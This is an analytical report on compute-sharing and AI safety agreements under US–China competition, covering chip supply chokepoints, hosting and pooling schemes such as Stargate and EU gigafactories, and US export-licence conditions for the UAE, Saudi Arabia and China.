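# Compute-sharing and safety agreements between AI developers and governments under strategic competition

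## Who makes these agreements, and what they promise

Governments make agreements about computing power and AI safety with each other and with the companies that build advanced AI. In a compute-sharing agreement, one party supplies chips, or time on machines it runs, to another that has too few. In a safety agreement, a party promises to let outsiders test its AI models, to stay within limits, or to warn others of dangers it finds. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin and see each other as rivals, which affects even agreements that include only one of them.

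### Chips, data centres and training runs

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and data centres house, connect, power and cool them. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI also finds that chips and the computing time to run them account for 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it has a breakdown.

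The chips are used first for training, when a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and keeps adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They are then used for inference, when the finished model answers its users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that this difference matters for sharing. The cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while a training run costs the same however many people use the result, so several states can sensibly split the cost of training.

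Engineers measure a training run by its total of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives developers a formula for working out the total from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, U is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice (their utilisation), and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, estimates it at between 20 and 60 per cent for language models.

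One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported using Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours, or 1.332 billion seconds. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes that the chips reached half that rate. Multiplying 1.332 billion by 989 trillion and by 0.5 gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10²³).

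Leading models take far more compute to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained on 16,384 H100s, and the Joint Research Centre estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly sixty times that of the small example. If utilisation was 40 per cent, the formula gives about 68 days of continuous running, which is within the two to four months that the Centre considers usual for the best models of that time.

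The formula is useful for drafting agreements because suppliers already know much of what goes into it. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold and how fast they are, and a company that rents out its machines also knows how long they ran. American export rules are based on chips' power, expressed as total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads) and then by six. But outsiders can use it only if the developer reveals the model's design and dataset size, and developers guard both. The Joint Research Centre prefers the hardware count for regulation partly for that reason. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable where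 legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

Compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do. The Centre describes a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, that used roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. This stage raised the average test score only slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but the Centre warns that techniques using so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including dangerous ones. A limit on training compute would cover the original training but not these later improvements.

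### Who controls the supply

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A year earlier, Abecassis and colleagues used an older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters and gave a similar share for the United States (75 per cent), a larger one for China (15 per cent), and 5 per cent for the European Union.

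Smuggling is one reason to treat any figure for China's computing power with care. It is a form of diversion, the passing of chips or computing capacity to a user or use that an agreement or licence forbids. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

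Where AI chips are located, who owns them and who uses them are separate questions. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most developers of leading models do not own the chips they train on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems from anywhere. A government that counts the chips in its territory therefore learns little about whose models they are training.

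The United States hosts most of the AI chips but depends on other countries to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that provided over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon, and every factory that makes the most advanced chips needs them.

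Each of these firms is a chokepoint because the firm, or the government with authority over it, can hold up everyone downstream. The United States could not use these chokepoints alone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay opposing the policy, describes how the American export controls of October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes.

### The parties

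States enter these agreements with very different bargaining power. The United States and China have frontier developers at home, while nearly every other state has to buy, rent or borrow the technology. Abecassis and colleagues say these other states must choose between dependency (adopting American or Chinese systems that the supplier can later restrict) and weakness (holding back and falling behind). They advocate a third course, a joint project among middle-sized powers, so they have reason to overstate the drawbacks of the first two. But Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports behaviour that fits their description: many governments in the Global South put access to infrastructure and compute ahead of writing their own rules, and worry about access has made middle powers less willing to pursue strict governance.

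Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models, which governments want to test. Chip makers, including designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC, supply the hardware. To sell it abroad, they often need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer. The government can refuse the licence or attach conditions. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft own data centres and rent out computing capacity, so they are involved in most frontier training even when they haven't signed an agreement. Google trains frontier models, designs chips and rents out capacity, so an agreement with it may cover any of these three roles.

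Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models. They are small compared with the companies they examine. The British government committed £100 million over two years when it founded its institute in 2023, and Chatham House estimates that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. It adds that public agencies mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

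These agreements are mainly between two states or between a state and a company. When two states deal with each other, as the United States and China do in their dialogue on AI, no court or regulator has reliable power over both, so each must judge the other's conduct and respond to any breach itself. When a state deals with a company, as in the White House Accord between the American government and several technology firms, the state can use laws, licences and contracts, but the company usually knows far more about the technology. Arrangements often mix the two. In the deal that gave the United Arab Emirates access to American chips, governments settled the terms and companies deliver the hardware.

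### Access and restraint

In a compute-sharing agreement, one party gives another chips, hosted capacity, rented access or a share in a common facility. In a safety agreement, a party accepts testing, limits, disclosure or duties to warn, to reduce harm from AI. Many agreements contain only one of these two kinds of promise. For instance, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice without receiving compute in return.

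Agreements to share compute can include safety promises because whoever supplies the compute can attach conditions to it. For example, under recent American policy, a seller seeking a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That condition protects American buyers and is unrelated to safety, but a supplier could also set safety conditions, such as protection against theft, a ban on certain users, or tests before a model's release.

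How much a supplier can ask depends on the buyer's alternatives and on whether the buyer will need the supplier again. A customer who rents capacity needs the supplier every day. Abecassis and colleagues advise middle-sized powers to use as little foreign-owned compute as they can, because renting leaves them more exposed over time. The Cairo Review essay warns that suppliers could lose their leverage, because pressure at the chokepoints has spurred Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. The essay may be right about the direction, but the shift could be slow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. For now, a Chinese buyer who refuses American terms gives up a great deal.

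### How firmly a promise holds

An agreement is binding if it creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone can compel performance. It is enforceable if someone is able and willing to penalize a breach. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were binding for a year before they became enforceable. They applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act allowed no fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission insisted in its guidelines that the duties applied in the meantime.

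An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does better by complying than by breaching, even without an outside enforcer. Suppose a supplier delivers chips in instalments and stops if the buyer breaks a condition. The arrangement holds as long as the buyer values the next delivery more than breaking the condition, and the supplier values the payment more than keeping the chips.

An agreement is durable if it can survive changes of government, technology and relative power. A change of government can quickly undo a policy. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide framework for chip exports, and the next administration withdrew it in May 2025. Advances in technology weaken promises more gradually. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a promise of a fixed number of today's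 chips, or a cap at today's level, means much less after two or three years.

Verification, or checking whether another party is complying, matters to all these agreements because nobody can punish a breach they cannot detect. It also causes trouble in talks between the United States and China, the two leading powers. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wishes.

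### Strategic and commercial competition

Strategic competition is rivalry in which each state treats the other's gain in AI as a loss to its own security or standing. Competition between firms is usually milder. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, yet both have grown quickly in revenue and compute, and if either breaks a contract, the other party can sue. Unlike a state in strategic competition, a firm will normally sell to anyone who pays. Firms still have their own reasons to resist safety terms, since testing and disclosure cost money and may help a competitor.

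Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, to comply with earlier export rules. Each sale brought the company revenue, but supporters of tighter controls in Washington saw it as help to a rival. The American government stopped the exports in April 2025 and partly loosened its rules later that year.

The strategic view rests on the idea of a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals can no longer punish whoever holds it. Chatham House sees artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work, as the main prize of the race because of the hope that it would give its owner a national advantage nobody else could equal. A government that expects such a lead has little to fear from breaking a promise, so its rival has little reason to trust it.

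The Cairo Review essay disputes the premise that the competition is zero-sum. It describes this view as a story that took hold in Washington, argues that only speculation supports its claims about timing and consequences, and warns that it may bring about the arms race it describes. Nobody knows whether a decisive lead is possible, but governments act on what they believe about it. A government that expects a rival to break through will count a chip sale as a loss even if the breakthrough never comes. The disagreement matters because it affects the remedy. If the rivalry rests largely on a mistaken belief, talks and shared evidence could soften it. Chatham House, which sees structural barriers, thinks serious governance may have to wait for a crisis that makes the dangers of inaction plain.

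## Forms of compute sharing

In a compute-sharing agreement, someone other than the user keeps some control over the computing power, on terms that a government has set or accepted. This definition excludes ordinary commercial chip sales, because the seller has no say in how the buyer uses the chips after delivery. It also excludes ordinary cloud rental, such as a company renting machines from Amazon, because the owner keeps some control but no government has set or accepted the terms.

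Sales under an export licence are harder to classify. The buyer owns the chips, but the exporting government may restrict who uses them and can refuse the next shipment. Because the buyer and the government both have power over the hardware, the sale counts as sharing even though the buyer pays for the chips as usual. US licences for chip sales to the Gulf states are the main example.

Apart from licensed sales, compute sharing takes four forms. A public body can allocate machine time to researchers. A country can host a data centre owned by a private, often foreign, company. Users can rent remote access to machines elsewhere. Several parties can fund a joint facility.

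| Form | Who owns the chips | Where they are | Who decides their use | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public allocation | A government, university or company that contributes them | Usually in the country that runs the scheme | A public body that selects the users | The public body, or a contributor that withdraws |
| Hosting | Usually a private company | In the host country | The owner and its main customers | The owner or the host government; the exporting government can stop new chips |
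| Remote rental | A cloud provider | Anywhere | The customer, within the provider's terms | The provider, or a government with authority over it |
| Pooling | The members, a joint body or a private consortium | In one or more member countries | A joint board, often in proportion to contributions | The joint body; the exporting government can stop new chips |

The differences matter most when the parties are in a dispute. A provider can close a rented account at once, wherever the customer is. A supplier in a dispute with a host country can stop deliveries and software updates, but the host's police and courts still have power over the chips already there.

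### Public machines for researchers

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners since the launch.

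NAIRR works largely as a broker. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a national portal and coordinate the companies, federal agencies and universities that provide the machines. According to GrantExec's grants listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers operations and coordination but not buying infrastructure. This keeps the scheme cheap, but researchers depend on what the providers choose to contribute.

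Britain buys its own machines. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 and offers free computing time to researchers, small companies and public bodies. In April 2026 it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, in a system called Isambard-AI, and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, in a system called Dawn, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither number had changed since the launch. To train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, Meta used three times as many Nvidia chips as Isambard-AI has.

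The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but an early step seems to have been delayed. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* announced £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold by spring 2026. At the end of July, *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as current parts of AIRR. It mentioned Zenith, another Cambridge machine, as capacity the department had helped fund.

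The same notice invites British research organisations to host a new £750 million supercomputer, whose first part should start operating in early 2028. The host will run the site, but DSIT will keep control of the policy on who gets computing time. A host university could therefore still have to apply to use the machine.

### Europe's joint facilities

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the EU and participating countries to buy supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it has deployed 12 supercomputers and is overseeing 19 AI factories, which offer computing time as well as free support for start-ups and small companies. The EU expects even the most advanced AI factories to develop mainly mid-range models, so it wants to add AI gigafactories, each with at least three to four times as many advanced processors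 as today's best AI factories.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out how the partners in a gigafactory divide its costs and computing time. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match its contribution. An industry-led consortium pays the rest, along with the running costs. The EU and the participating states receive access time in proportion to their funding. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and a single state matches it, each gets 17 per cent of the computing time and the consortium keeps 66 per cent.

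The EU can take its share in the gigafactories either by owning part of the equipment for at least five years or by promising in advance to buy time on it. EuroHPC JU's July 2026 call for bids uses the second option, which is close to ordinary renting. The public partners act as an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases help to attract private investors.

The public partners keep more power than a normal customer would have. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the funding states. The consortium must get this body's approval before selling access to foreign entities that might raise security concerns, changing who controls the facility, or significantly changing its strategic purpose.

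EuroHPC JU has not yet selected any gigafactories under this call. Bids to build up to seven are due by 12 November 2026, and it plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories running within 18 months. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* (2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion, which the EU hopes will attract at least €20 billion more. Most of the public money depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

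### Hosting: OpenAI's country partnerships

OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its American data-centre project. The company offers to help countries build domestic data centres and to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. In return, it asks them to invest in expanding Stargate. The initial goal was ten projects.

The United Arab Emirates came first. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out plans for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026, and for Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. A data centre in Loughton, Essex, England, was to run 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on 50 megawatts. At that ratio, the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 92,000 chips.

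At the end of October 2026, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still gave that year as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts, but called progress on the site unclear. A host can also lose its compute to a hostile neighbour, whatever its contract with the supplier. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE in March, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. The UAE is reportedly reworking its plan for a five-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate is the first phase, into a network of smaller and better-defended sites. That would raise costs and could slow large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

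In Britain, the weak point was the contract, which did not commit OpenAI to pay for computing capacity. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the government in July 2025, and two months later its *Introducing Stargate UK* announced a project with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time, meaning it would consider taking computing capacity from Nscale. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing electricity prices and Britain's copyright rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* adds that OpenAI did not take up the chips it had lined up, though OpenAI says it is still exploring the project.

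Stargate UK was a hosting arrangement for the government and a rental arrangement for OpenAI. OpenAI could withdraw without breaking any firm commitment to the government.

Something similar happened in Norway. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a plan by Nscale and its Norwegian partner Aker to give local start-ups and researchers priority access, with surplus capacity going to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. In April 2026 OpenAI pulled back from the planned 230-megawatt site and Microsoft took its place, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026), which cites CNBC. Aker and Nscale were responsible for the local priority access, so it could survive the change of tenant, but they had committed only to "work to provide" it.

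OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards partnerships that need no new data centres. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* extended the country programme to education, health, skills training and cybersecurity, and OpenAI (2026) named eight countries, including Estonia, Greece and Kazakhstan, as the first in its education scheme. These governments receive a service that runs on OpenAI's compute, but they cannot use that compute to train their own models, so the schemes are not really compute sharing.

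### Renting, and China's offers

Renting compute suits governments that lack the electricity to host it. At Loughton, grid officials reportedly told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, and IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft has ended its contract for the site. A government that rents machines in another country can start much sooner because it doesn't have to wait for power at home.

Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign compute provider could expose a customer's data and algorithms, tamper with a model's behaviour, or end access if international tensions rise. They think better security built into the hardware could make exposure and tampering much harder. It would not stop a provider from ending access, because the provider can switch off the machine without seeing inside the customer's model.

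China makes its offers to developing countries mainly through diplomacy. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September China presented an action plan that included training and cooperation on digital infrastructure, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. These initiatives refer to safe AI in general terms and do not commit China to supply a specific number of chips or hours of computing time.

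China may also have few chips to give, because Huawei's output is small and every chip sent abroad is one fewer for Chinese developers. Open models are much easier to share, since anyone can download them, and Abecassis and colleagues note that even American start-ups increasingly use Chinese ones. But a country still needs chips to run a model for a large population, and it must get them from another supplier or pay for remote access.

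### Which texts contain safety terms

The UK's agreement with OpenAI has the fullest safety language. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on technical information, under which the two sides will work together to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing information with the AI Security Institute and joint work on safeguards. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It specifies no quantity of compute, and neither side's promise depends on the other's.

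The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* between the American and British governments follows the same pattern. It lists exports of chips, data centres and models and, as a separate item, closer work between the two countries' AI institutes. Nothing in the list makes the exports conditional on the institutes' work.

OpenAI's security terms for country partnerships commit it to assessing the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some models may be too dangerous for certain locations. Nobody can access its models or systems without its direct approval. It also consults the American agencies that oversee export controls. These terms could stop theft or a reckless deployment, but OpenAI wrote them and judges whether it has met them, and the host country gets no right to test anything.

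The many controls in the European rules protect Europe's strategic interests. The gigafactory article in the Council of the European Union's regulation covers foreign ownership, security of supply and annual audits of how the EU's machine time is used, but it does not require testing of the models that users train. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended* promises compliance with "AI governance frameworks". That probably means the AI Act, whose duties apply to developers wherever they train their models.

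Users of the research schemes face even fewer requirements. Bruch lists interpretability (the study of how models work internally), security and trust among NAIRR's goals, but these are research subjects, not conditions of access. In Britain, DSIT wants the host of its new supercomputer to meet cybersecurity standards, which protect the machine from intruders. These light requirements are reasonable while public machines are too small to train frontier models, but they will be harder to defend if the gigafactories work as planned, because those are meant partly to train such models.

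### A joint laboratory for middle powers

All these schemes give users a share of a machine. Some proposals go further and would have states build a frontier model together. In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" combine their computing power, researchers and data. Bridge powers are countries with strong research and some compute, but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone.

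Their cost estimates for 2028 extend 2025 figures at constant rates of growth. The most expensive training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, cost about $480 million, excluding staff. Such costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, which gives 0.48 × 2.4³, or about $6.6 billion, for a leading run in 2028. The hardware for a leading cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, which gives 3 × 1.9³, or about $20.6 billion.

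These figures could be far too low. The blueprint's notes quote a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion in the projection. The notes also repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method behind the figures has serious limitations. Each figure covers a single run or a single cluster, while a leading laboratory may need several in a year.

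The partners would start with far less compute than the United States or China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had large clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint counted on five European gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027, but on the current timetable they will open in 2028 at the earliest. If the EU attracts the full €30 billion and spreads it over seven sites, each will get a little over €4 billion, well under a third of the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028.

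Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would not have to match American spending. It could link data centres in several countries for a single training run, though they concede that concentrated compute performs slightly better. They note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and they propose pursuing new research directions rather than relying on scale alone. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes researchers who have already left for American laboratories, whom the project would have to persuade to come back.

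The plan has a more basic weakness as a route to independence. It acknowledges that the partnership would in practice run on American chips, so Washington could still hold it up by refusing licences.

The proposal calls for a few core facilities, with others spread among the members. Each state would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and could receive rights to use the models in proportion to its contribution. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, because waiting for every government to agree has slowed earlier collaborations. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

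People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The blueprint borrows CERN's system of proportional contributions, but the comparison is misleading about military work and openness. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. The AI partnership would rely on trade secrets, and the blueprint lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits to members. In those respects the partnership would be closer to Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which the blueprint also cites as a model.

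### Whether pooling adds another racer

A partnership of this kind would add a competitor to the race to build advanced AI. Developers who already feel pressed by their rivals might then cut back on testing to stay ahead. The blueprint's language gives some support to this concern, since it urges states to act before a "critical window of opportunity" closes.

Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They argue that many leading researchers dislike the big companies' secrecy and that a project known for responsible development could attract them. Companies would then have to improve their conduct to keep their staff, in a "race-to-the-top". The partnership would also have no shareholders who want quick profits. But the blueprint offers no evidence that researchers' preferences have changed how a frontier company behaves, and high salaries and access to the largest clusters give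 researchers reasons to stay at the companies.

How much the project intensified the race would depend on its success. If it stayed a year or two behind the frontier, American and Chinese developers could ignore it, and its members would gain little of the bargaining power that the blueprint promises. If it came close, it would have real influence over international rules but also put pressure on its rivals.

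The members could make that pressure less dangerous by agreeing in advance to firm rules, such as letting outsiders test their models or stopping training if a model showed certain dangerous abilities. The blueprint makes responsible development a strategic goal of the partnership, but it includes no such test or stopping point. Without such rules, a partnership that had spent tens of billions to catch up would be as tempted as everyone else to keep going.

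A laboratory that included the United States and China could avoid the problem by replacing competing projects instead of adding to them. The two countries, which have the most compute, would each have to give up part of their lead, perhaps in exchange for the other's restraint. Middle powers can start their own project without waiting for the two countries to do this, which is much of its appeal.

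## Access to American chips on conditions

Conditional access means supplying compute on terms that the supplier can later tighten or withdraw. The United States uses this approach more than any other country because American firms design most AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules.

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine what they can buy without a licence. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 contains the United States' closest partners in export control. BIS can change the terms quickly because the law allows it to issue a final rule without first consulting the public. Its July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal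 Register.

### The United Arab Emirates

In late 2023 G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, responded to a demand about its links to China by announcing that it would cut ties with Chinese technology firms and sell its Chinese investments. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes the decision to American fears that China could get advanced US technology through the company. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* had no doubt that the investment was meant to shut out Chinese money.

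An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the investment. Despite its name, the agreement was between G42 and Microsoft, which drafted it in close consultation with the two governments. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said it covered the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI" as well as trade and security law. But the US government's power over the companies came from the export licences they needed for every shipment of advanced chips.

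Microsoft says it had to meet strict cybersecurity and national-security conditions to get its licences. Those granted under the Biden administration allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. By November 2025 it had licences for the equivalent of more than 60,400, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The A100 is an older model with about a third of the H100's peak speed, so 60,400 A100s are equivalent to roughly 19,000 H100s.

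In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE, the host of Stargate UAE and the larger campus planned around it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) put the promised access to chips into export law. BIS took the UAE off its lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Group A:5. It still requires a licence to send advanced chips there, but it exempts a list of approved buyers:

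- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42

Only G42 and Core42 have a deadline. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews its approval. If they apply for renewal, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

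Nobody outside the administration seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news service covering the region, that they had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake, which it has reportedly discussed with potential buyers. Becoming American could also hurt G42's business, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data kept outside American jurisdiction, and an American company must hand over data to US law enforcement under a warrant, wherever the data is stored.

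The deadline gives Washington a chance to withdraw the chips if technology leaks to China, and something to trade in wider economic talks. But the UAE also has bargaining power. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and already owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose money if its supply of chips stopped.

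### Saudi Arabia and China

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each company, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The July 2026 rule then exempted G42, but not Humain, from applying for licences until at least April.

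The rule's stated reasons help explain why the UAE did better. BIS praises the country's export controls and has an officer there to watch for diversion. It also cites the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran and its investments in the United States, worth more than $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to Washington's strategy towards Iran. A buyer can therefore gain better access to chips through favours unrelated to how it uses them.

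China gets access on much narrower terms. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse any application to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

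Besides protecting supplies for American customers, the seller must keep its total shipments of a product to China and Macau to no more than half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the licence application must list those from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. This could give the US government a rare view of who uses a large Chinese data centre. But once the chips are in China, its main sanction is to refuse the next licence.

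The policy treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. Chips for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, while the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of refusal. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that it was enforcing the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explained. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

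### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting out AI chips became a large business in South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted chip sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies there built data centres and sold computing time to Chinese customers, who appeared to be allowed to rent the restricted chips.

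The American government moved to restrict this trade in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November even though the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

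A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS adds up the capacity they use across data centres that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

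The supplier must also obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own clients, including whether any that appear non-Chinese have Chinese owners. If the data centre refuses to provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit also covers clients who train or provide models for Chinese companies.

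These duties continue after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to later rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. Operators already providing that much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

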